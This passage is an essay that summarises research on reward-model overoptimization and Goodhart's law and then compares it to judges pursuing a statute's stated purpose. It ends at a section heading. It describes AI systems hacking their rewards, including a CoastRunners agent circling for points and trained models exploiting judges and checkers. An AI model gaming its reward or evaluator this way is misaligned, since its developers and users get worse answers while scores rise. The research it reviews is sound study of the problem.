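Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and say which they prefer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe how developers turn such choices into a score. They start with a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers, and have it write two answers to each of many prompts. People pick the better answer in each pair. The developers then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, so that its scores predict those choices. Under the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

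1 / (1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A))),

where *s* is the score. If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead about 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

Best-of-*n* sampling is one way to optimise against the finished reward model. The language model generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The language model stays the same, and a larger *n* means more optimisation pressure.

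Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model, over many rounds, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that, unlike in ordinary training on examples, the system keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score. Some of these answers will be unlike anything in the original comparisons, and their scores may be badly wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

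Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has gone by the KL divergence between the system and its starting point. They take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. If a system used to give two answers equally often and now always gives the first, the KL is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-*n*, the KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. During reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score, so that the system needs a higher score to offset each move away from its starting point.

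### The gold-model experiment

Checking whether answers are improving would normally require asking people again at every step, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this by using a fixed reward model in place of people and treating its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. This gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. It chose one answer from each of 100,000 pairs, a tenth of which the researchers set aside for testing. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices, and optimised language models against each proxy.

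The proxy score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score well:

- for best-of-*n*, *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β log *d*)

A larger α means a bigger initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n* (these values are invented).

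| Answers sampled, *n* | KL | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at *d* = 2, which takes about 147 samples. Drawing 60,000, about 400 times as many, would lose a third of the gain. At *d* = 4, the chosen answers are no better than a single unselected one.

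With the best-of-*n* formula, the gain always falls to zero at twice the *d* of its peak. With the reinforcement learning formula, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's *d*, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second formula can't be right everywhere, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

The best-of-*n* formula also predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers chose it after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000.

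Both curves describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winning answer among ten samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with the best gold score of all the winners, 0.55.

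Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. The coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size, so the peak gold score could be roughly predicted from that size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

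Reinforcement learning moved the system much further from its starting point, as measured by KL, than the other optimisation method did for a similar improvement. A KL of 10 therefore doesn't represent the same optimisation pressure under both methods. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. Noise alone would not explain it. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall. Extremal Goodhart could cause a fall if, for example, longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, and the reward model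 therefore gave ever higher scores to answers far longer than any in its training data.

The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of human raters. Human raters sometimes prefer answers that only look right, so optimising against their choices could go wrong in ways this set-up leaves out. The proxies also shared an architecture with the gold model, and the researchers warn that correlation between reward models might make results differ in real use.

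### Methods without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Since there is no separate score to exploit, one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

Rafailov and colleagues found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They used three such methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for the KL limit, which restricts how far a model can move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often the results beat the summaries in the dataset. Under all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting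 points. With the loosest limits, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under one method, IPO, which tries to enforce the KL limit more effectively.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in *d*, which they had used for best-of-*n*, fitted about equally well. The study is therefore good evidence for the rise and fall, but not for one formula over the other.

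Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the comparison data, which contain no information about answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first answer over the second and the other favouring the second over the first. If the starting model gave these two answers equal probability, training only has to keep them equal. A model that gives each of them half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer. In a small simulated task, the researchers saw a substantial share of the probability move to sequences absent from the training data.

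### More data and newer models

Researchers find the same pattern with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, in place of a reward model trained on comparisons. When the researchers trained a system on medical questions and tested it on a harder set, proxy and gold scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, but the gold score had fallen below its peak and the gap between the two had grown from 29 to 44 points. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

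Overoptimization can also occur without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The answers copied the expected vocabulary but were no more precise at identifying defects.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, identify conditions under which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then rises. For example, a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks them all correctly, so picking the highest score does no harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes Gao and colleagues' result as proof of Goodhart's law.

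Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but could not find a clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified theory, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction *p* of all possible responses suits any given prompt. If *C* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest KL allowed, the average gain in quality can't exceed

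σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pC*)).

Either the search or the data can therefore limit the gain. If *p* is 0.5% and the search is unlimited, the gain is at most about 2 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 4 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data only doubles the maximum gain.

The researchers tested the predicted effect of dataset size with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They built up to 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts and evaluated each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of selection. These peaks grew roughly with √log *C*, which accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation across settings. The pattern held when added noise changed a third of the preference labels. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log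 *C* fitted about as well.

Aouad and colleagues say their result explains the initial rise that Gao and colleagues observed, in which gains grow with √KL. But their theory predicts a ceiling on gains, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a fall after the initial rise. To show that the ceiling is nearly reachable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response with the best possible estimate of its quality from the available comparisons. The average score of the chosen responses then equals their average quality, so harder optimisation can't reduce that quality. This equality may not hold for a trained reward model. Their main experiment measures the height of the peak but not what happens beyond it.

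The two studies also differ on whether the optimization method matters. Gao and colleagues needed different curves to fit best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues found the same growth with data for best-of-*n* and for a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning that gives more weight to high-scoring responses in a fixed pool. They did not train a language model by reinforcement learning, so their result is weak evidence against the earlier finding.

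The limit on the search is another reason for caution about the formula. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL of about 8. Unless *p* is around 0.5% or lower, the formula implies that this limit, rather than the shortage of data, would have held back the proxies with the most comparisons. The experiments therefore support how gains grow with data better than how the formula combines the two limits.

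### Why rare, large errors matter

The effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on how often its errors are very large. Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores them correctly except for one in a thousand, regardless of quality, to which a fault adds between 10 and 1,000 points. If developers pick the highest-scoring of ten answers, probably none will have a faulty score, and the quality of the winner will average about 0.9. If they pick from 10,000, several will almost certainly have faulty scores, and the one with the largest bonus will win. Its quality will average about 0.5, the same as an answer chosen at random.

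In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model *M* = *G* + ξ, the faulty scores give the error ξ a heavy tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also considers a goal that has a maximum and is independent of the errors. As selection gets stronger, the goal improves and then levels off if the errors are exponential, but if they follow a power law, it improves and then falls back to its average without selection.

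For the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how narrowly one can select candidates before selection may do harm. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, it is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A high correlation across ordinary candidates is therefore weak evidence that the best-scoring candidate is good.

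They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user and underestimates how addictive the content is. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its true satisfaction was only 986, while another version's was 56,539. They don't claim that this simple simulation shows what happens in practice.

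Errors may also depend on the goal, which can make matters worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have heavier tails for worse outcomes. A very high score then most likely belongs to a terrible outcome, so optimising the measure drives the goal down without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, strong selection still raises the goal, whatever the correlation between the two. This is an example of their benign case.

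Their other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is near zero, its minimum. Selecting for high scores then pushes the goal towards zero, which they call a strong Goodhart effect. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. Once the selection threshold is high, doubling it cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of its previous value for one such error, and to about an eighth for another with a lighter tail. Very large errors are rarer when the tail is lighter, so a large error is stronger evidence that the goal is near zero.

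El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case where higher scores go with lower values of the goal among the top candidates, even if the goal ends up no worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call the effect weak if the goal only returned to its average.

### What a KL penalty can't fix

A KL penalty discourages the system from moving to answers where the reward model may be unreliable, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment it brought no measurable benefit over stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. The penalty made the system settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

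A test on newer models supports these findings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge and checked the results with a 120-billion-parameter gold judge. The researchers trained the model without a penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and found similar exploitation of the training judge every time. A much heavier penalty would presumably prevent this by holding the model close to where it began, but it would also prevent most of the learning.

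The penalty can even do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied systems rewarded by an automatic checker that accepts some incorrect answers. In one setting, ordinary training made the system exploit the checker less, but a strong KL penalty cancelled that improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the system close to the starting model's mixture of correct answers and exploits, which helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would reach.

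*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that steers training towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the system barely affect its reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. The method worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments, including one in which a GPT model compared the answers.

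The penalty also has a mathematical limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting model, some system has an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence from that model. Suppose the starting model produces an answer scoring above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. Answers above 1,000 then occur once in a billion. Raising their frequency to 1 in 100 adds about 15 points to the average score and raises the KL divergence to about 0.15. Answers above a million are far rarer, but raising their frequency to just 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 answers in every 100,000 are as good or bad as before, so the average score rises a lot with almost no real improvement, while the penalty barely increases.

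With light-tailed errors this can't happen, because a small KL divergence allows only a small increase in the average score. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty improves the answers without limit. Even in the heavy-tailed case, the theorem shows only that such a system exists, and training may well find a different one.

Kwa and colleagues checked the scores of two open reward models. Most of the samples looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A system that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points, so this would be a poor way to exploit the reward model. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts and could have missed a more effective string.

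If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, there should be no overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues clearly observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved high score also tend to make an answer worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

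## Where does the comparison with reward models hold, and where does it fail?

Each part of a reward-model experiment has some counterpart in the reading of a statute, but some counterparts are much closer than others.

| Part | In a reward-model experiment | In reading a statute | Is the counterpart real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | A number for every answer | How far a reading advances the stated purpose | Partly. People can often rank readings by one purpose, but they can rarely score them, and a list of purposes gives several rankings. |
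| Target | What people would prefer, or the gold score that replaces it | The legislative bargain, in the argument examined here | Disputed. Some scholars deny that a legislature has any such target. |
| Optimiser | A procedure that selects or reinforces high-scoring answers | A judge, an official or an AI system that chooses among readings | Yes, though a court usually compares only a few readings. |
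| Distance from the starting point | KL divergence from the original system | How far a reading lies from what lawyers expected | Only loosely. |
| Turning point | The distance at which the gold score peaks | The level at which more of the purpose starts to cost the enactors more than it gives them | Probably, where the omitted costs grow, but nobody can observe it directly. |

One could build a rough legal measure of distance by asking 100 lawyers to predict a ruling. If 20 predict the reading the court adopts, the KL divergence between their forecast and the outcome is log 5, or about 1.6. If only one does, it is about 4.6. But this measures how surprising the ruling is, and a court can surprise lawyers by reading a statute very narrowly as well as by relying heavily on its purpose.

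A single case also applies little optimization pressure. Choosing the best of five readings corresponds to a KL of about 0.8, whereas the OpenAI researchers sampled up to 60,000 answers. But pressure can build up over a series of cases. A KL penalty measures distance from the original system however long training lasts, while lawyers usually argue from the latest precedent. A court could therefore raise the stringency of the river statute from 4 to 6, then 8, then 10, with each step looking like a modest extension of the last.

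The comparison is weakest on measurement. The researchers could watch the gold score fall, but nobody keeps a second score for judgments, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how often judges or officials pass a turning point. The experiments do show that an optimiser with a fairly good proxy can pass one while the proxy score keeps rising.

### What carries over

Reward models and statements of purpose both leave information out, and both agree with their targets mainly in familiar cases. In unfamiliar cases, the losses are in what the proxy omits, such as the accuracy of an answer or the budget of a river town, so they can't be detected from the proxy alone.

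Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, describe something very similar without mentioning machine learning. They suggest thinking of one part of a statute as a concession that one faction made to win another's support elsewhere in the bill. A court that extends that part to new situations enlarges the concession, and beyond some point part of the coalition would not have supported the bill. They are discussing operative provisions, but a purpose clause that widens those provisions would enlarge the concession in the same way.

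### Is there a target at all?

An interpreter can miss Congress's intent only if Congress has one. The best-known reason to doubt that it does comes from political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". *Lost in Translation* (Lupia and McCubbins, 2005) quotes him as calling legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression".

His argument draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Suppose three equal-sized blocs must choose between strict limits on river pollution, mild limits and no law.

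- The downstream bloc prefers strict limits to mild ones, and mild ones to no law.
- The towns prefer mild limits to no law, and no law to strict limits.
- A budget bloc thinks that half-measures waste money. It prefers no law to strict limits, and strict limits to mild ones.

Strict limits beat mild ones by two blocs to one, mild limits beat no law, and no law beats strict limits. If the legislature votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last wins. The chair who sets the order of votes can therefore get any of the three results, so it would be odd to call the outcome the will of the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

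Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that when at least two people choose among at least three options, no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible combination of preferences. Richard McKelvey showed that a long enough series of majority votes can lead a group to one policy when every member prefers another.

Lupia and McCubbins think legal scholars have read too much into these theorems. Arrow's theorem requires only one troublesome combination of preferences for each voting rule, and it implies nothing about how often such combinations occur. If three voters rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible combinations, and only 12 produce a cycle like the one above. The share grows with more options, but legislators' preferences aren't random. The political scientist Bernard Grofman adds that real legislatures don't show the instability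 that people infer from Arrow's theorem.

McKelvey's result assumes that a group can always vote again without any time or effort and that everyone knows what each policy would do. Shepsle and Barry Weingast had argued that rules about committees and amendments keep decisions stable. William Riker replied that a majority can change the rules too. Lupia and McCubbins answer Riker that no majority can repeal some limits, such as how much time and attention people have. Because reopening a decision uses up both, groups often keep the one they made.

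This reply shows that voting cycles don't make collective intentions impossible, but it doesn't show that a legislature has any. A law may last only because nobody has time to change it. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, thinks the debate about adding up preferences is a distraction. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have left such decisions to its general counsel. Members of Congress have not given a bill's sponsors that kind of authority. On Doerfler's account, they share little more than the intention to enact the text, and the idea that a statute has a single author is a useful fiction.

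Other scholars defend a more substantial notion of legislative intention. Richard Ekins argues that legislators share an intention when they adopt a common plan, though he doubts that Congress, with its many veto points, produces coherent plans as reliably as a parliament does. South, in *Are Legislative Intentions Real?* (2014), makes the more modest claim that individual legislators form real intentions, and that a parliament acts on those that prevail when its members adopt the "whole package" of a law.

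The legislative bargain is also open to doubt. Manning supplied much of the argument that judges should respect compromises, but in *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015) he denies that anyone can identify a "legislative deal" as a plain matter of fact. He relies partly on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's questions about whether the thoughts of members who voted no count, whether the president's view counts for more than a senator's, and whether the views of drafters and lobbyists count. Even a complete record of everyone's thoughts would not answer these questions, because the answers depend on how one thinks a legislature ought to work.

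So an interpreter must partly choose the target, and there are at least three candidates.

The joint gain of the enacting blocs is the closest match for a gold score because it varies along a scale. But no bloc promised to maximise that total, and a court that maximised it would take away whatever a bloc had won by holding out.

Another possible target is the set of outcomes that every pivotal bloc would have accepted, which depends only on the blocs' separate preferences. Suppose the chair arranged the votes so that mild limits won, and the downstream bloc and the towns then passed them over the budget bloc's objection. A judge who read the mild limits as strict ones could truthfully claim that a majority preferred strict to mild. But the law needed the towns' votes, and the towns would have preferred no law to strict limits. The cycle in majority preferences therefore undermines any appeal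 to the majority's favourite policy, but it doesn't undermine this test. Because the test doesn't require a collective intention, Shepsle can deny that Congress has one and still write about the terms a faction would reject.

The pivotal blocs are hard to identify in practice. Jorgensen and Shepsle point out that a member may oppose an amendment and then support the amended bill, or may vote for an amendment hoping it will kill the bill. If a bill passes by 90 votes to 10, no group of twenty was pivotal, so the test protects only people such as a committee chair who could have stopped the bill alone. The test also only separates outcomes that are acceptable to all the pivotal blocs from those that are not, without ranking the outcomes within either group.

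Sometimes the blocs disagree about a statute's purpose. In one of Jorgensen and Shepsle's examples, one faction insists on full protection for the nation's air and another on allowing some pollution in pristine areas. Neither will give way, so they enact both. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare this to choosing an even chance of $100 over a certain $50. As with the vague word in the river statute, each faction has accepted some risk of losing in court. But if courts always favoured the more ambitious aim, the first faction would be certain to win, which the second never agreed to.

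The target could also be the public good, which includes the interests of people whom the blocs ignored. If Stack is right that a purpose clause states the most public-regarding part of a law, the clause may be a better proxy for this target than the exemptions are. Applying the clause too aggressively could still harm the public, because everyone eventually pays for a river cleaned at ruinous cost. But people disagree about the public good, and a judge who aims directly at it is no longer asking what the enactors agreed to.

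The argument that pursuing a statute's stated purpose hard leads to outcomes the enactors never accepted fits the second target best, but the curves from the experiments look most like the first. A defender of the argument therefore does better to borrow the general mechanism from machine learning without the picture of a single falling score.

### A purpose can help to make its own target

A reward model estimates what people prefer, so if it gives a high score to an answer they would dislike, the score is wrong. A purpose clause is enacted by the legislature, which gives it some power to settle what the statute is for, so it isn't just an estimate of what legislators want.

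*The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, recounts how OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained a system to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. They rewarded it for points, and it learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses while it hit other boats and sometimes caught fire. This was a failure only because the researchers wanted it to win the race rather than just score points. One could likewise argue that if a legislature has declared that it wants healthy rivers, an official who pursues them relentlessly is obeying it.

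Bell (1999), in *Legislative History Without Legislative Intent*, offers some support for this view. He argues that a legislature's explanations of a statute deserve legal weight because the legislature made them public, whatever its members privately wanted. He is writing about legislative history, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to an explanation that the legislature enacted.

South reports that in *Lacey v Attorney-General (Qld)* (2011), six judges of the High Court of Australia called a collective legislative state of mind a fiction. They held that stating Parliament's intention means stating the result of applying rules of interpretation that drafters and courts both know. Every Australian jurisdiction has a rule that courts should prefer readings that promote a law's purpose. If intention is whatever the rules produce, then a stated purpose helps determine the intention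 and can't be merely a poor estimate of it.

The best reply is that the rest of the statute has the same authority as its stated purpose. Congress enacted the ADA's fifteen-employee threshold just as it enacted the aim of eliminating discrimination. A purpose clause can make healthy rivers one of a statute's goals without making them the only one, and an authoritative goal can still leave open how far to pursue it. *Lacey* doesn't support maximising a stated purpose either. If legislators know that courts use purposes to reject hostile readings, they accept that use when they vote, but not every stronger use.

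The difference still matters where the operative provisions are silent and nobody bargained over the silence. The purpose clause may then be the only thing the legislature decided on the point. An interpreter who follows it would be filling the gap with the legislature's own words, and probably no bloc would have reason to object.

### The operative provisions limit the search

A reward model returns a single number, while a statute states its purpose alongside definitions, thresholds, exceptions and penalties. These provisions restrict the interpreter's search, which a number can't do. They are also evidence about the target, as the river towns' subsidy was, whereas a score of 7.2 doesn't show what the reward model left out.

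But interpreters often need the purpose to understand the limits. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to end certain military operations within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but as Doerfler points out, everyone agrees that this doesn't exempt today's president. Readers know that the exception covers only a declaration made since the operation began, because they understand that Congress was trying to restrain the president. That inference is plainly right, but a judge could use the same method to shrink an exception that somebody had fought for, and the text alone wouldn't always rule this out.

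AI developers also add limits, such as a KL penalty or a ban on certain outputs, so the contrast is partly one of degree. It is greatest where the statute is precise. When the operative provision uses a word like "appropriate" or "undue", it gives the interpreter little more than a direction, and lawyers are most likely to cite the purpose in those cases.

### People read it, and they share practices

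Stephen Gageler, a judge of the High Court of Australia, opens *Legislative Intention* with a cable that the British government sent to Australia's governor-general in August 1914: "War has broken out with Germany. Send all State Governors." The governor-general telegraphed the news to the governors rather than sending them to the front. Gageler uses the example to argue that a faithful agent works out what the sender meant from the conventions and relationships they share.

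An official who read the river statute in this spirit would not evacuate the towns, even though doing so would make the river very clean. A reward model reflects such limits only if it learned them from the comparisons or its earlier training. If it happens to give an absurd answer a high score, the optimiser will find and use that answer.

Doerfler also concludes that a concession known only to a few negotiators is not part of a statute's context. He treats a statute as a kind of conversation, which depends on what both sides know, and a statute addresses citizens as well as officials. This is a reason not to treat a hidden deal as the target, but the target can still include limits that anyone can read in the statute, which matter most to the argument.

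Shared practices are also better at blocking absurd readings than ambitious ones. People can't use common sense to distinguish a stringency of 6 from a stringency of 8. The justices in *Pulsifer*, the sentencing case, shared these practices and still disagreed about the statute's purpose.

Judges must usually explain their decisions, which forces them to reveal how much weight they gave a purpose. But written reasons don't by themselves stop a judge from pursuing a purpose too far. In one recent experiment, a reasoning model acting as a judge also worked through its reasons before giving a score, and the system in training still learned to exploit it. A court's reasons are a stronger check because people who can reverse the decision read them.

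### Courts and legislatures can correct mistakes

When an optimiser exploits a reward model, the users who get worse answers may not notice, whereas the river towns would notice the harm and could sue the agency, appeal if they lost and then lobby the legislature. One of the legal system's clearest advantages is that people harmed by something the statute's stated purpose leaves out can alert someone able to act.

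Correction is often quick when a mistake is obvious and affects powerful companies. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that the law's definition of an autonomous vehicle accidentally covered many new cars with ordinary features such as automatic collision avoidance. The legislature repealed the law and passed another with a more careful definition.

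The US took much longer to fix its export controls on powerful computers. In 1991 the government restricted sales of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary machines improved, it raised the threshold in six steps, reaching 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could exceed any threshold by linking cheap computers together, but the government kept the same measure until 2006. The paper counts almost seven years in which the controls bore little relation to their purpose. Both examples involve badly chosen terms rather than over-pursued purposes, so they are evidence only about how quickly errors are corrected. A misread purpose might take longer to correct, because the interpreter can point to words in the statute as support.

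Jorgensen and Shepsle note that a coalition unhappy with a ruling may legislate on the subject again. But the blocs that made the original deal may have lost their seats. And if legislators have too little time to reopen their own decisions, as Lupia and McCubbins argue in explaining why those decisions are stable, the same shortage would keep them from reversing most court rulings. Katzmann (2012), then a federal appeals judge, discusses ways for Congress to signal its meaning better and for courts to tell Congress about problems they find in statutes. These changes would reduce the delay, though someone would still have to assemble the votes.

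An appeal corrects a judge's error only if the higher court doesn't share it. If every court treats the statute's stated purpose as something to maximise, an appeal may increase the pressure to maximise it.

Unlike legislatures, AI developers can save a copy of a system at many stages of training and go back to the best one. A legislature can loosen its limits on river pollution, but it can't reopen a factory that closed under the stricter ones.

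### Its authors may write it strategically

People who draft a purpose clause may care a great deal about what courts will do with it, while those who compare answers for a reward model usually have little interest in steering the finished system. Opponents of legislative history have long made a similar complaint. According to Lawrence Solan, they argue that somebody may plant statements in the record to influence judges. A sponsor who loses a fight over an exemption could likewise write a broad purpose clause to try to get the same result from the courts.

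Errors that a sponsor writes into a purpose clause would all favour the sponsor, unlike random errors in a proxy, which point in every direction. The sponsor's incentive to shape the clause also grows with the courts' reliance on it. If judges use a purpose only to reject readings that would defeat the statute, a broader clause gains the sponsor very little. But if they choose whichever reading serves the purpose best, one adjective in the clause might gain the sponsor more than a whole section of operative text.

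Unlike a planted speech, the clause needs a vote in both chambers, so opponents have a chance to object. They can demand that a second, competing purpose be added, but they may not see the need if they expect the operative provisions to protect them.

Victoria Nourse's *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2012) includes a principle for legislative history that could help: later textual decisions trump earlier ones. Applied to purpose clauses, it would favour an exemption that legislators added in the last week over an aim that a sponsor wrote two years before. Because the principle depends on the order of events inside Congress, a court would have to look at successive drafts to apply it, and some textualists would refuse.

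### When the purpose is the ideal and the rule is the proxy

*The governance misspecification problem* reverses the comparison by treating a rule's terms, rather than its purpose, as the proxy. It borrows three concepts from AI safety. The ideal specification is what a system's designer wants, the design specification is what the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves. In law, the paper treats a rule's purpose as the ideal specification, its terms as the design specification, and the rule as officials and courts apply it as the revealed specification. Misspecification occurs when the terms fail to carry out the purpose.

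The paper's clearest example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape recorders, so it regulated those devices in detail. Its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A few years later, a company began selling the Rio, an early portable MP3 player that copied music from hard drives. The record industry sued, and a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply, although it recognised that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act". An interpreter who cared only about limiting digital copying would have reached the opposite result.

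The paper warns that officials may treat the proxy term as an end in itself, as Goodhart's law predicts. To prevent this, it recommends stating the purpose in the statute, and even instructing courts to interpret every provision to carry out that purpose. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, but its advice is nearly the opposite of a warning against relying on them.

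The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they use "purpose" for different things. In the paper, the purpose of a rule against vehicles in a park may be a complex weighted combination of safety, clean air, quiet and other goals, which nobody may be able to state in full. A purpose clause is someone's attempt to state it. If the full purpose is that hard to state, a one-sentence clause is also a proxy for it, and so is a list of aims without their weights.

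One statute can therefore have both problems. Suppose the river statute bans ten named chemicals and requires "appropriate" limits on discharges. Factories switch to an eleventh chemical, unknown when the bill passed. The list has now failed as a proxy for harmful pollution, and the purpose clause is a good guide to what it missed. In the same year, the agency cites that clause to justify limits so strict that the towns would have refused the law. The clause is a poor guide to how much the towns should pay.

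The paper borrows another example from Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow than an instruction to drive safely, though it forbids some safe driving and permits some that is dangerous. A judge who knew why the limit existed could sensibly excuse a driver who sped up to avoid a crash. But the safest way to drive is very slowly, or not at all. The limit of 55 also reflects how much time the legislature was willing to make drivers give up for safety, and the aim of safe driving leaves out that tradeoff.

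The key question in a disputed case is whether the gap between purpose and rule was an accident or a concession. The paper treats the exclusion of hard drives as an accident, in which Congress misjudged which technology would matter. But computer makers had an obvious reason to want their products left out. If they had demanded the exclusion as a condition of their support, a court that applied the Act to the Rio would have served the Act's purpose but broken the deal. As with the disputed wording in *King v. Burwell*, a court can't tell from the text alone which it was.

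### Going beyond the enactors can be legitimate

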